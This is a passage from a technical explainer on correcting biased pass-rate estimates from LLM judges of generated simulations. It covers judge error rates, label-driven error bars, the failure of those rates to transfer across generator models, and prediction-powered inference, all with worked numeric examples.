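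Judges like this are not rare. *TRAVL* (2025) found that two older video models, Video-ChatGPT and LLaVA-NeXT, tended to call every video plausible, so they were accurate only on the plausible ones. If a judge gives every video the same verdict, no formula can recover the true pass rate from its verdicts.

### Labels and error bars

To estimate $a$ and $b$, an expert labels a sample of simulations that the judge has also assessed. The uncertainty in both rates carries over into the corrected estimate. With $n$ unlabeled simulations, $m_1$ labeled as right and $m_0$ labeled as wrong, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

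$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_1}}{(a-b)^2}.$$

In the first example, 500 judged simulations and 100 labels each for correct and wrong simulations give a corrected pass rate of 0.46 ± 0.10 at 95% confidence. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 0.60 ± 0.04, which is a narrower interval but a biased estimate. Judging a million simulations would only reduce the ±0.10 to ±0.08, because the number of labels would still limit precision. Most of the uncertainty from the labels comes from the wrong simulations, which the judge assesses less consistently, so extra labels should go mainly to them. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples.

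If the expert instead labeled 200 random simulations and ignored the judge, the estimate would be accurate to ±0.07. Using the corrected judge is therefore worse than using no judge, unless the same labels can be reused for several test sets. The condition that Lee and colleagues derive implies that a judge equally accurate on right and wrong outputs must be correct on at least 85% of each to have any advantage. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

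### Why the rates don't transfer

A single pair of rates cannot cover every criterion. The judge in *VideoRSI*, for example, was much worse at finding geometric faults than at finding camera collisions.

The rates also depend on which model wrote the simulations. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions. The difference $a - b$ was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using one model's rates to correct the other's score could reverse which model scored higher and give a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. For mathematics, another judge had nearly the same $a - b$ for both models (0.64 and 0.67).

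The published results for *SimuScene* show the same problem with simulations. The judge accepted 80% of DeepSeek-R1's right animations ($a = 0.80$) and 8% of its wrong ones ($b = 0.08$). After the smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning, the judge passed about 14% of that model's playable videos, while people passed 19%. Correcting the 14% with DeepSeek-R1's rates gives 8%, which is further from 19% than the uncorrected figure. The judge was much stricter on the trained model's videos, as its agreement with people implies that it accepted only about 56% of the right ones. Developers therefore need new labels whenever they change or retrain the generator, even if the judge stays the same.

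### A few labels and many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the expert's result and uses the judge only to refine it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and a more efficient version, PPI++, in 2024. In the form that Fiedler gives, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labeled}}),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the share of labeled simulations that the expert found right, and the two pass rates are the judge's on the unlabeled and labeled simulations. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the expert's.

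Suppose an expert finds 46% of 200 random simulations correct. The judge passes 62% of these 200 and 60% of another 2,000. The labeled sample was probably a little better than average, so with $\lambda = 0.6$ the estimate becomes 0.46 + 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 0.45. For a judge with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.30$, the 95% margin shrinks from ±0.069 to ±0.054, as if the expert had labeled about 330 simulations. With the weak judge from *VideoRSI*, it would shrink only to ±0.067, but the judge would do little harm because the estimate depends mainly on the expert's labels.

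Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled simulations to be a random sample of those under evaluation. Suppose 70% of an old labeled set were right but only 50% of the new simulations are. With $\lambda = 1$ and the stronger judge, prediction-powered inference would give 57%. Rogan and Gladen's correction would give 50%, provided that $a$ and $b$ had not changed. Prediction-powered inference is generally the better choice for a developer with fresh random labels. Rogan and Gladen's correction is more useful when the labels come from a deliberately unbalanced set, such as one with many planted faults.

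Most recent applications to model judges involve text. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) combines human votes on chatbots with verdicts from GPT-5.2, which matched the votes only 68% of the time, and filters out verdicts likely to differ from people's. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next. Cao and colleagues make a related correction to graded scores by fitting a regression to human ratings, but it adjusts each video's score instead of estimating an average for the whole set.
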